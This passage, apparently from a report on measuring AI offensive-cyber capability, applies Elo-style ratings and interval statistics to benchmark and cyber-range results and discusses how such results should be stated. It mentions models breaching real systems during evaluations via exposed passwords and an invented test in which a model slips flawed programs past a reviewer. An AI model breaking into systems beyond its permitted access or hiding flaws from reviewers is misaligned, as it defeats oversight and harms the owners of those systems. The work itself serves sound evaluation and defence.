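Suppose a tester runs one AI system against four versions of a network, each better defended than the last. Plotting the four success rates against the strength of the network gives a *success curve*. The plot requires a numerical scale for opponent strength, like the one chess has used for decades, rather than descriptions such as "has recent patches" or "has a security team".

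### Ratings for attackers and opponents

The Elo system gives every chess player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. For an attacker and an opponent, the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

P is the attacker's chance of success, A is the attacker's rating, and D is the rating of the opponent, which can be a network, a judge or a laboratory task. If the ratings are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. Every 400 points added to the attacker's rating multiplies the odds of success by ten, so an attacker 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and succeeds 91% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change them. Testers therefore have to pick one network and give it a rating by convention.

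Chess organisations update ratings after each game because players improve. An AI model and a stored copy of a network stay the same, so testers can finish all the runs and then find the ratings that best fit all the results. In this invented example, an old model has a rating of 1,200 and a new one has a rating of 1,400.

| | Network rated 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 76% | 50% | 24% | 9% |
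| New model | 91% | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 26 | 26 | 15 |

The new model is 200 rating points better against every network, but the gain in its success rate depends on which network the tester chose. Against a very weak network, rated 400, both models would succeed at least 99% of the time, so the gain would be less than one percentage point. The formula assumes that an improvement moves the whole success curve sideways without changing its shape. Testers can check this assumption if they have results at several opponent strengths.

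### The same formula in exams and economics

The statistician Georg Rasch developed a model of exam results in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. His formula is the same as Elo's but in different units, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 rating points. The main difference is that a question replaces one of the players, which suits tests where the opponent never reacts.

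Exam boards use statistical models like this to compare candidates who took different exams, which works if the exams share some questions. Hacking tests need a similar link. Nobody has published results for the same AI model on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's easier and harder ranges, so we can't yet put the two on one scale. One AI model with a middling score on both would be enough to place them roughly.

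Economists use a related formula, the *contest function*, for lawsuits, lobbying and wars. If the attacker puts in resources a and the defender puts in d, the attacker's chance of winning is:

a^r / (a^r + d^r)

The number r measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. With r = 1, a = 10^(A/400) and d = 10^(D/400), this is the Elo formula. If two sides are evenly matched and the attacker doubles its resources, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59% when r is 0.5, to 67% when r is 1, and to 80% when r is 2. Testers can estimate r by running the same model against the same network with several different budgets.

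The contest function probably fits hacking badly at the extremes. It gives even a tiny budget some chance of success, but a model may need a minimum number of tokens to explore the network. It also implies that a large enough budget will beat any defender, which is false if the target has no flaw the attacker can reach.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is a good place to try the formula because it has targets at several predicted strengths and results for two models. The targets are real systems such as phones, routers, browsers and databases. According to *FrontierCyber*, each challenge specifies the system, the goal (for example, reading the contacts on a phone) and the model's starting position, tools and budget. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model proves it has reached the goal by recovering a hidden piece of text.

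When a challenge has no planted flaw, Irregular can't know in advance how hard it is, so it predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have already examined the code, the attacker's starting privileges and the likely number of steps. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the runs, reviewers also look for partial progress. In one set-up, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model with access only to the browser, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should have blocked.

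In September 2026, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Implied gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 408 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 154 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 198 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

The last column comes from turning the Elo formula round:

A − D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

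On Easy targets, this puts GPT-5.6 Sol 315.3 rating points below the targets and GPT-6 Astra 92.5 points above them, a gain of about 408. If GPT-6 Astra had gained as much on Medium targets, it would have solved 65% of them, but it solved 30%. One number therefore can't describe the improvement, because the Easy result would greatly exaggerate the progress on Medium targets and the Medium result would leave out most of the progress on Easy ones.

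Chance could explain some of the difference between the gains. Irregular gives totals of 86 and 34 solved challenges out of 226. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, one split that fits all the published figures is 43 Easy, 107 Medium, 69 Hard and 7 Elite. With tiers of that size, if the three true gains were equal, chance would produce a spread this wide about one time in 15. So GPT-6 Astra probably did improve more on Easy targets.

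Another possible explanation is that some real systems have no flaw that any current model could exploit. Suppose this is true of 60% of the Medium targets. Then GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.5% of the rest and GPT-6 Astra solved 75%, a gain of about 280 rating points instead of 154. The basic Elo formula can't represent this limit, because its success curve always approaches 100% as the attacker improves. Testers can add a lower maximum to the formula, but they need results from several models to estimate it.

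Both models also did better on Hard targets than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy targets than on either. This doesn't establish that the Hard targets are truly easier, since a gap like GPT-6 Astra's nine percentage points would arise by chance about one time in five if the two tiers were equally difficult. But if the difficulty predictions worked well, the models should have done much better on Medium targets than on Hard ones. Irregular warns that any single prediction may be wrong and recommends looking at results across the whole suite.

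Testers who want a success curve should therefore place targets on the horizontal axis by measured difficulty, and use predicted difficulty only to choose a good range of targets. They should measure difficulty with one group of models and draw curves for another. If they used the same models for both, a lucky success would make the target look easier and the model look stronger.

A target's difficulty also changes over time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (9.6%) in an earlier round. In the September comparison, nominally the same model solved 34 of 226 (15%), a gain of 88 rating points. Its scores on Irregular's other two suites did not rise, so better elicitation is not an obvious explanation. The set of challenges had changed, and luck may have played a part. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's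 September score with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier one gives a gain of 304 rating points, while the gain within the September comparison was 216.

Irregular tries to prevent this by comparing models only on the same *snapshot*, a dated version of the challenges, software and scoring rules. The models also have to run at the same time, because an unchanged snapshot can become easier as researchers publish flaws and attack techniques that a later model may know about.

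### What a score of 0% or 100% can establish

The formula for turning a success rate into a rating gives minus infinity at 0% and plus infinity at 100%. The usual margin of error also fails at these rates. It is proportional to the square root of P(1 − P)/n, where P is the success rate and n is the number of attempts, so it is zero when P is 0 or 1. A model that succeeded in both of its attempts would appear to have a success rate of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

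Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When there are few trials, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The "exact" method also works, but its intervals tend to be a little too wide.

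The exact method finds the range of true success rates compatible with the result. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. If its true success rate were 73.5%, it would still succeed 12 times in a row 2.5% of the time (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025), so the exact 95% interval runs from about 74% to 100%. The Wilson interval starts at 76% and the Bayesian one at 75%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. The model is probably at least 177 rating points above the network, but the result sets no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs put it at least 160 points above. We can't tell from the success rates alone which of the two models is stronger.

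If an attacker fails in all of n attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 60 straight failures, for example, the limit is 5%. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because a success rate of 3/n gives roughly a 5% chance of n failures in a row. When n is small, the rule sets the limit too high, so testers should use the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

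FrontierCyber has only seven Elite challenges, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The rule of three gives an upper limit of 43% on each model's success rate, and the exact calculation gives 35%, so GPT-6 Astra might still solve a third of all targets like these. The results are some evidence that Elite targets are harder for GPT-6 Astra than Hard ones, because at its 39% success rate on Hard targets it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. They are almost no evidence of this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would fail all seven 27% of the time at its 17% success rate on Hard targets.

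Scores near 0% or 100% are also unreliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, when it had four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. That is a gain of about 709 rating points, but the figure depends on Astra failing only two challenges. If it had failed one, the gain would be about 830 points, and if it had failed three, about 638.

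The 262 challenges also come from only 19 programs, which OpenAI says differ in language, compiler settings and protection. A model that understands one version of a program will probably do well on the others, so the results carry less information than 262 independent trials. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of clustering makes intervals too narrow. The same problem arises when testers repeat a challenge. If a model fails five times at each of the seven Elite challenges, treating the results as 35 independent failures gives an upper limit of 8%. But if the five attempts at a challenge always fail or succeed together, the correct limit is still 35%.

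All 12 runs on Zero Energy were against one network, so the interval from 74% to 100% estimates how often GPT-6.2 Astra would beat that network again, not the share of similar networks the model could beat. Testers would learn more about that share from one run against each of 12 different networks.

A score of zero also doesn't show how long the opponent will hold out against newer models. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the leading models scored close to zero on a set of hard single-skill tasks until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn, though the tools around the models also changed in that period. Measuring partial progress can give earlier warning, since a model that finds a real flaw but can't yet exploit it is closer to success than one that finds nothing.

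### When attackers beat different defenders

A single scale works only if attackers rank in the same order against every defender. Suppose attacker A is good at finding software flaws and attacker B is good at finding passwords. Network X runs old software but has strict login rules. Network Y is fully patched, but its staff reuse passwords. A would probably do better than B against X, and worse against Y.

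| | Network X | Network Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Attacker B | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A usually beats X, X usually stops B, B usually beats Y, and Y usually stops A. Because these results form a cycle, the Elo method gives all four the same rating and predicts a 50% success rate for every pairing. Each prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points, and more runs would not reduce the error.

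*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains why. When every player meets every other, fitting Elo ratings guarantees only that each player's average predicted success rate matches its actual average. Many different tables of results have the same averages, so they produce the same ratings.

Three programs that play the board game Go beat one another in a circle. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a rival program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a group of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

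Testers can check whether one scale is enough before they publish a rating. If it is, the gap in rating points between two attackers should be the same against every defender, apart from chance. The invented example fails this check because A is 482 points ahead of B on network X and 482 points behind on network Y. The FrontierCyber gains of 408, 154 and 198 points also fail it, but GPT-6 Astra is ahead on all three tiers, so a single rating would rank the two models correctly and misstate only the size of the gap.

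Balduzzi and colleagues propose two remedies. One gives each player, besides its rating, numbers that describe which opponents it does unusually well or badly against. With two of these numbers per player, the method picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings. The other remedy, *Nash averaging*, weights each task using an imaginary game in which one side picks the AI system and the other picks the task. Adding copies of an easy task then does not change the ranking.

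Both methods have drawbacks for measuring danger. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), a later comparison of ranking methods, points out that adding copies of a player can still distort the first method's results. It also notes that Nash averaging may base a ranking on just a few tasks and can't give important tasks more weight, which a tester who cares more about power stations than online shops would need. Fitting a single scale more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), statistical corrections to such a scale could not make up for its failure to allow for circles.

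The simplest remedy is to publish the full table, with a row for each attacker, a column for each defender, and the number of successes and attempts in each cell. An organisation whose network resembles network Y can look at that column instead of the average. Readers can also calculate ratings from the table using their own weights, but they can't recover the table from the ratings.

A full table of five models and six networks, with ten runs per pairing, takes 300 runs, or about $50,000 of computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Testers who have only a few days with a new model will have to leave some cells empty. They should mark those cells as untested rather than fill them with predictions from the Elo formula, because the formula would miss an unexpected result.

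### Cost to succeed

When two models both succeed every time, as the two Astra models did in their completed runs on Zero Energy, testers can compare the resources each used to succeed. Resource use has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish models, or networks, after success rates reach 100%.

A time limit has a similar effect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so if the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted only successes within 15.4 hours, the model's score would be about 50%. GPT-6 Astra's would be lower, since its median was 42.6 hours. Testers can calculate such scores for any limit from the records of finished runs. AISI already publishes something close to this for The Last Ones, a graph of the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens spent. These scores are only approximate, because a model told about a deadline might work differently.

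The cost of failed attempts also has to count, so the fair measure is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose one model costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time. The first model needs five attempts on average for each success, which costs $500, compared with $400 for the second. Counting only the successful attempts would make the first model seem to cost a third as much as the second. If no attempt succeeds, testers can report only how much they spent without a success.

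Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per successful solution, across all three of its suites, was roughly a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The estimate assumes that both models charge the same price per token, so it compares token efficiency, not what a customer would pay. The two models also solved different sets of challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved many more of the Easy ones, which may be cheap to solve, and perhaps also some expensive ones that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve. Comparing costs only on the challenges that both models solved would show how much of the difference comes from greater efficiency rather than from the mix of challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or slightly higher.

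Cost per success is most meaningful when the attacker can keep trying, as on an unwatched network. If a security team closes the way in after one failure, the attacker can't try again, so testers should report the success rate and cost of a single attempt.

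## From the test opponent to opponents in the world

To use a success curve to judge real danger, testers also need to know how common each kind of network is and which kinds attackers will target.

The simplest method is a weighted average of the success rates. Suppose 70% of organisations are weakly defended, 25% are moderately defended and 5% are hardened, and a model succeeds against them 90%, 40% and 2% of the time. An attack on an organisation picked at random then succeeds about 73% of the time:

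0.70 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.05 × 2% = 73.1%

The weak organisations contribute 63 percentage points of this average and the hardened ones contribute 0.1. If a new model beat hardened networks half the time, 25 times as often as the old one, the average would rise only to 75.5%.

Weighting by harm shows a much larger difference between the two models. Suppose a successful attack costs a weak organisation £10,000, a moderate one £100,000 and a hardened one £10 million. The expected loss from an attack on a random organisation is then £26,300 with the old model and £266,300 with the new one, a tenfold rise even though the average success rate hardly changed.

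Total harm also depends on the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine different attacks and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. If AI left the success rate unchanged but tripled the number of attackers and doubled how often each one attacked, the harm would rise sixfold, and no test on a cyber range would show the increase. The paper relies on human experts, and on language models that simulate experts, to translate benchmark scores into estimates of these factors. Its results are therefore partly informed guesses, but readers can identify which guesses they disagree with.

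### Which targets attackers choose

The average success rate of 73% applies to an attacker who picks targets at random, and few do. A criminal who wants money can scan thousands of organisations and attack the weakest, so the relevant rate is close to 90%. For a foreign state that wants the designs held by one hardened laboratory, the relevant rate is 2%.

Important targets aren't always hardened, though. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which a patch already existed. Testers who assume that every target a state attacks is hardened may therefore underestimate the state's chances of breaking in.

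A low success rate also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts at 2% each, the chance of at least one success is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range, 50 attempts would cost about $8,400, which is trivial for a state.

The attacker's chance of success falls quickly if each failed attempt might alert the defender, who would then shut the attacker out for good.

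| Chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

With a 10% risk, even unlimited attempts would succeed only about 17% of the time, because the defender usually reacts before an attempt succeeds.

The 64% also assumes that the attempts are independent. A success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance on each attempt against any hardened network, or that one hardened network in 50 has a hole the model always finds and the others have none. In either case, a criminal who attacks 50 different networks has about a 64% chance of getting into at least one. A state that attacks the same network 50 times has a 64% chance in the first case but only 2% in the second. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running many attempts against each of several hardened networks and checking whether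 the successes cluster on a few.

### Evidence on real defenders

The shares of 70%, 25% and 5% are invented. A good place to look for real British figures is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It asked about the five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security: firewalls, secure configuration, access controls, protection against malicious software, and updates.

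| | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Two-factor login for some or all systems | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Some security monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal plan for responding to an incident | 25% | 57% | 76% |

The first column mostly describes very small firms, because most businesses are very small. Weighting by employees or customer records would make the typical target look much better defended. The answers also come from the businesses themselves, and a business with a policy of installing updates within 14 days may not follow it. Only 155 large businesses took part, so their figures have a margin of error of at least about seven points.

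Testers can't yet use these figures to weight a success curve. A tester who built a network without prompt updates or monitoring would want to know how many real businesses lack both. In the survey, 66% did not report a 14-day policy and 52% did not report any monitoring, so the share without either could be anywhere from 18% to 52%. Analysts with the individual responses could count the common combinations, and testers could then build a network for each.

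### What the NCSC has seen

In September and early November 2026, NCSC officials said they had not seen attacks rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. On 24 November the agency reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if some of the attackers were existing criminals who had switched to AI tools, though the later report may also reflect newer information.

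According to Martin, these attackers mostly combined software that security professionals had built for authorised tests with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC says the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failures, but are noisy and easy to detect. It also found that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

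None of the attacks exploited new weaknesses, but this is only weak evidence that AI can't find new ones. An attacker with plenty of unpatched targets has no reason to spend money looking for an unknown flaw. The reports fit the upper end of the success curve, where networks are weak and attacks often succeed, and provide little evidence about hardened networks.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's response to the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy result, published on 1 December. The agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British enterprise networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or a stricter government framework. In the survey, about 30% of large businesses lacked controls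 in all five Cyber Essentials areas. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

It advised taking systems off the internet where possible, patching the rest "within hours (rather than days)", monitoring them continuously, and replacing or disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch. Only a third of businesses had a policy of patching within two weeks, so a test network patched within hours would represent very few of them.

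### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. One reason is that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off everyone who works from home. Martin reports that Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because defensive mistakes can do so much harm and success is hard to measure.

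This argument is strongest for actions that affect a whole company and are hard to undo. It is weaker for disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes, and weaker still for software makers, who can look for flaws in their own code before customers install it. Chismon's own guidance reflects some of this, because its criteria for automation include how far the effects reach and whether they can be undone.

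Another common argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counters that an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender may notice it at any of them. Which point matters more depends on whether the defender is watching for attacks, and about half of British businesses reported no monitoring.

Balassone and colleagues dispute that attackers must have the advantage. In their matches between AI agents, attackers broke in more often than defenders fully protected a working service, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they call this near-parity. But with only 46 attempts on each side, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers', so the result doesn't settle whether attackers have the advantage.

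The case for defenders rests partly on their control of the network. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the environment and can install monitoring, make changes, and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They will need investment and disciplined adoption of AI to realise this advantage, according to the review. This is compatible with Chismon's view, because he describes what defenders can do now and the review describes what they could do.

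Defenders may also get the best models first. AI companies can give vetted defenders access to abilities that safeguards withhold from the public, and the NCSC's December advice cites reporting that open models trail the best ones by four to six months. That lead helps firms that adopt new tools within weeks, but not those that take a year. The illegal resellers also make the lead insecure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a country can lose that access.

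Patching is the clearest sign of progress. According to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. But a patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was.

Whether better AI helps attackers may also depend on how good it already is. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) on what happens when both sides invest more in cybersecurity. In a hypothetical example of how the advantage can change hands, an attacker and a defender separately search a program that has ten flaws. The attacker wins by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

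| Share of flaws the attacker's AI finds | Attacker's chance if the defender's AI is equally good | Attacker's chance if the defender still finds only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

When both sides improve, the attacker gains at first because there are more discoveries and the defender still misses many. Later the defender finds nearly everything and the attacker has little left to exploit. The last column shows what happens to a defender who doesn't keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the same objection to optimistic conclusions: they assume that companies will actually invest in defence. (The example treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first.)

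On this evidence, AI probably favours attackers for now against organisations that patch slowly, but it could come to favour defenders where someone pays for the defensive work. A single answer for all organisations would be as misleading as the 73% average.

### How long a test result stays valid

A test result remains an accurate record of what a model did to a particular network, but conclusions about real organisations go out of date. If AI mainly strengthens attackers, the reassuring conclusions go out of date first. Suppose better attack tools raise the success rates against weak, moderate and hardened targets from 90%, 40% and 2% to 95%, 70% and 20%. The average rises from 73% to 85%, and the rate against hardened targets rises tenfold. Alarming conclusions go out of date first if AI mainly helps defenders. Suppose the success rates stay at their original levels, but organisations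 improve until 40% are weak, 40% moderate and 20% hardened. The average then falls to 52%. If both changes happen, the average is 70%, close to the original 73%.

Results for weak networks probably stay valid longest, because those networks change slowly. The share of British businesses with controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas was 29% in 2020/2021 and 24% in 2025/2026. Results for hardened networks can be out of date within months. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's chief executive, had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer". The NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

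Testers therefore need to repeat a test the model failed when better models or attack tools appear, even if the network is unchanged. If the model succeeded, they need to repeat the test when many organisations have closed the route it used. They can save money by first checking whether the route still exists, which may take only an afternoon and require no new runs.

### Checking tests against real incidents

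If a success curve is right, AI-assisted attacks should succeed far more often against weak organisations than hardened ones, after allowing for how often each is attacked. Real incidents can test this. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC forecast that AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027, and the attacks it reported in November 2026 broadly fit. But the NCSC both made the forecast and gathered the evidence, so this is not an independent check.

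In the breaches survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of micro businesses, even though large businesses are much better protected. Large businesses have more staff to receive phishing emails and more worth stealing, and they are more likely to notice an attack. Differences in detection alone can make well-defended firms appear to be breached more often than poorly defended ones. Suppose intruders get into 40 of 100 poorly defended firms, which notice a quarter of the break-ins, and 15 of 100 well-defended firms, which notice four fifths. A survey would find 10 victims in the first group and 12 in the second.

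The figures also depend on how the survey is run. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that another government survey, which questioned organisations a few months earlier, found that 82% of medium and large businesses had suffered a cyber incident in the past year. The breaches survey found 65% for medium businesses and 69% for large ones. Comparing counts from different surveys therefore can't show whether attacks have increased.

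Failed attacks are even harder to count. Fifty known successful AI-assisted break-ins would mean a success rate of 50% if attackers tried 100 targets, but 0.05% if they tried 100,000. A firewall that blocks an attack rarely records whether an AI system was involved. Many successful attacks also go unreported. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation.

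The NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks are noisy may partly reflect which attacks investigators recognise as AI-assisted. Suppose half of such attacks are noisy, and investigators recognise 80% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Then 94% of the attacks they identify as AI-assisted will be noisy. The victims aren't a random sample either, since attackers chose them, often because they looked easy to attack.

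For hardened targets, a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If attackers made only ten attempts that year, each with a 2% chance of success, all ten would fail about 82% of the time. Even with a 20% chance of success, all ten would fail about 11% of the time.

Accidents during testing leave better records than crimes do. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The developers can look up what each model tried, so they can count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. But the targets were few and were not a random sample.

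Researchers could get a fairer sample by choosing organisations at random, asking permission, and searching their networks thoroughly for intruders. Organisations that refuse may be less secure than those that agree, but the search would find some break-ins that surveys miss. To count failed attacks, researchers also need records of the attacks that were blocked. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will at first detect and block attacks, could supply some of these records if it logs every attempt in the same way and notes how well defended each organisation was.

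## Stating results and danger thresholds relative to the opponent

Most people who act on a test result see only a sentence or two about it, and such a short summary can easily omit the opponent. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* quotes the AI Security Institute's full conclusion, which covers only small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. The title reports how well the model did but doesn't describe the network.

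### A form of words

A tester can prevent some of this by writing the result so that the opponent is hard to cut out:

> *Model and version*, with *tools, budget and safeguards*, achieved *goal* in *number* of *total* attempts against *opponent*, starting from *position*. If the opponent noticed, *consequence*. The test omitted *the factors most likely to change the result*.

For GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, the statement would be:

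> A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research computers in 12 of 12 attempts on Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network. It worked without human help, internet access or its hacking safeguards. It started inside the network with no login, but with more access than the testers intended. Automatic controls could block its tools, but nobody could shut it out of the network. The test did not include a security team, cloud services or real users.

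The last sentence takes the most judgement. Every test leaves out many things, so testers should list the few that could change the answer and, if they know, say whether each omission makes the result too high or too low.

Persuasion results also need a comparison group. The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison on mistaken economic beliefs would read:

In one experiment, GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued with Americans who held a mistaken belief about the economy. After three rounds, 34.4% of those who had seen no warning gave up the belief, compared with 22.1% of those who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT favoured the other party. Participants could argue back, and the model faced no penalty if they grew suspicious. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so some participants might have changed their minds without it.

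The starting position here is what the audience already believes. Reporting the result for two audiences adds only a few words and stops readers from treating 34.4% as a property of the model.

A deception result needs the judge's false alarm rate. For the invented test in which a model hides flaws in programs, a complete statement would be:

> Model X, with $2 of computing per program, got 30 of 100 flawed programs past a reviewer who had ten minutes for each and could ask one question. The reviewer, who knew that some programs had flaws, also rejected 10 of 100 honest ones. Rejection had no further consequences for the model. The test did not include reviewers who had no reason to expect flaws.

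Without the 10 honest programs, readers couldn't tell this reviewer from one who rejects half of all good work.

In biology, the control arm's result belongs in the same sentence as the AI arm's. For the hands-on trial by Hong and colleagues:

Four of 77 novices given the leading models of mid-2025 without safety filters grew cells, assembled DNA and produced a harmless virus within eight weeks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory with supplied materials and did not need to conceal their work. The result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raising it by as much as 7. The trial did not include trained biologists, screened DNA orders or newer models.

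A reader could easily take "AI gave novices no significant help" to mean that the trial ruled out a gain.

### Five hours and five months

Few newspapers would print 80 words of conditions, and the coverage of Zero Energy shows how a result can be misreported without them. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Many outlets compared these two figures. 陈 (2026), *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, has an accurate subheading that translates as "experts spent five months setting the problem, AI solved it in five hours". Life.ru's *Модель OpenAI решила за 5 часов задачу* (2026) described in its headline a task that the model solved in five hours and for which experts needed months. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) named ChatGPT as the attacker and British security as the target.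 The institute had tested a pre-release model, with its hacking safeguards off, on a fictional company's network.

Thesis9 points out that the comparison is between building the test and passing it, rather than between human and AI attackers. Tests generally take longer to build than to pass. A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack Zero Energy from the same starting position as the AI, but no human attackers took part. The five hours was also the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was about three times as long.

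The five months do matter to testers, because two models beat the range the first time the institute used it.

The headline of Constantin's article avoids the false comparison and reports only that the model passed Britain's hardest hacking test for AI in five hours. A version of the same length could describe the opponent:

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened but unmonitored test network in all 12 attempts. The AI Security Institute had switched off the model's hacking safeguards and accidentally given it a head start. A typical attempt took 15 hours and cost $168.

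Both adjectives are necessary. Without "hardened", readers may assume that the target was easy, and without "unwatched", they may assume that the model outwitted a security team.

### A floor, not a ceiling

According to 陈, the AI Security Institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the new behaviour it saw suggests that the models can do more than the published results show. That claim is about the models' ability, so a success rate of 100% can still greatly overestimate how often they would succeed on a monitored network. An example with a hypothetical security team shows how large the overestimate can be.

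Suppose the team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the attacker and permanently shutting it out. An attack that would succeed after h hours on the unwatched network then has a 0.9^h chance of succeeding.

| | Length of attack | Unwatched network | Watched network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 hours | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 hours | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, if better tools made every run as short as its fastest | 5.3 hours | 100% | 57% |

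In the middle row, the unwatched result overstates success on the watched network by 80 percentage points. Yet it also understates the model's ability, because better tools would nearly triple its success rate against the same security team. (In reality the risk of detection depends on what the attacker does as well as on how long it takes, and a model that knew about the team might work more slowly and quietly.)

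A floor also applies only under the conditions of the test. The models started inside the network, so the result doesn't set a floor for how often they could break in from outside. They were also tested without safeguards, so it doesn't set one for the public version with its safeguards on. The institute's phrase would be harder to misread if it included these conditions, as in "With a foothold and without safeguards, the model can do at least this."

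### Who decides what counts as hardened

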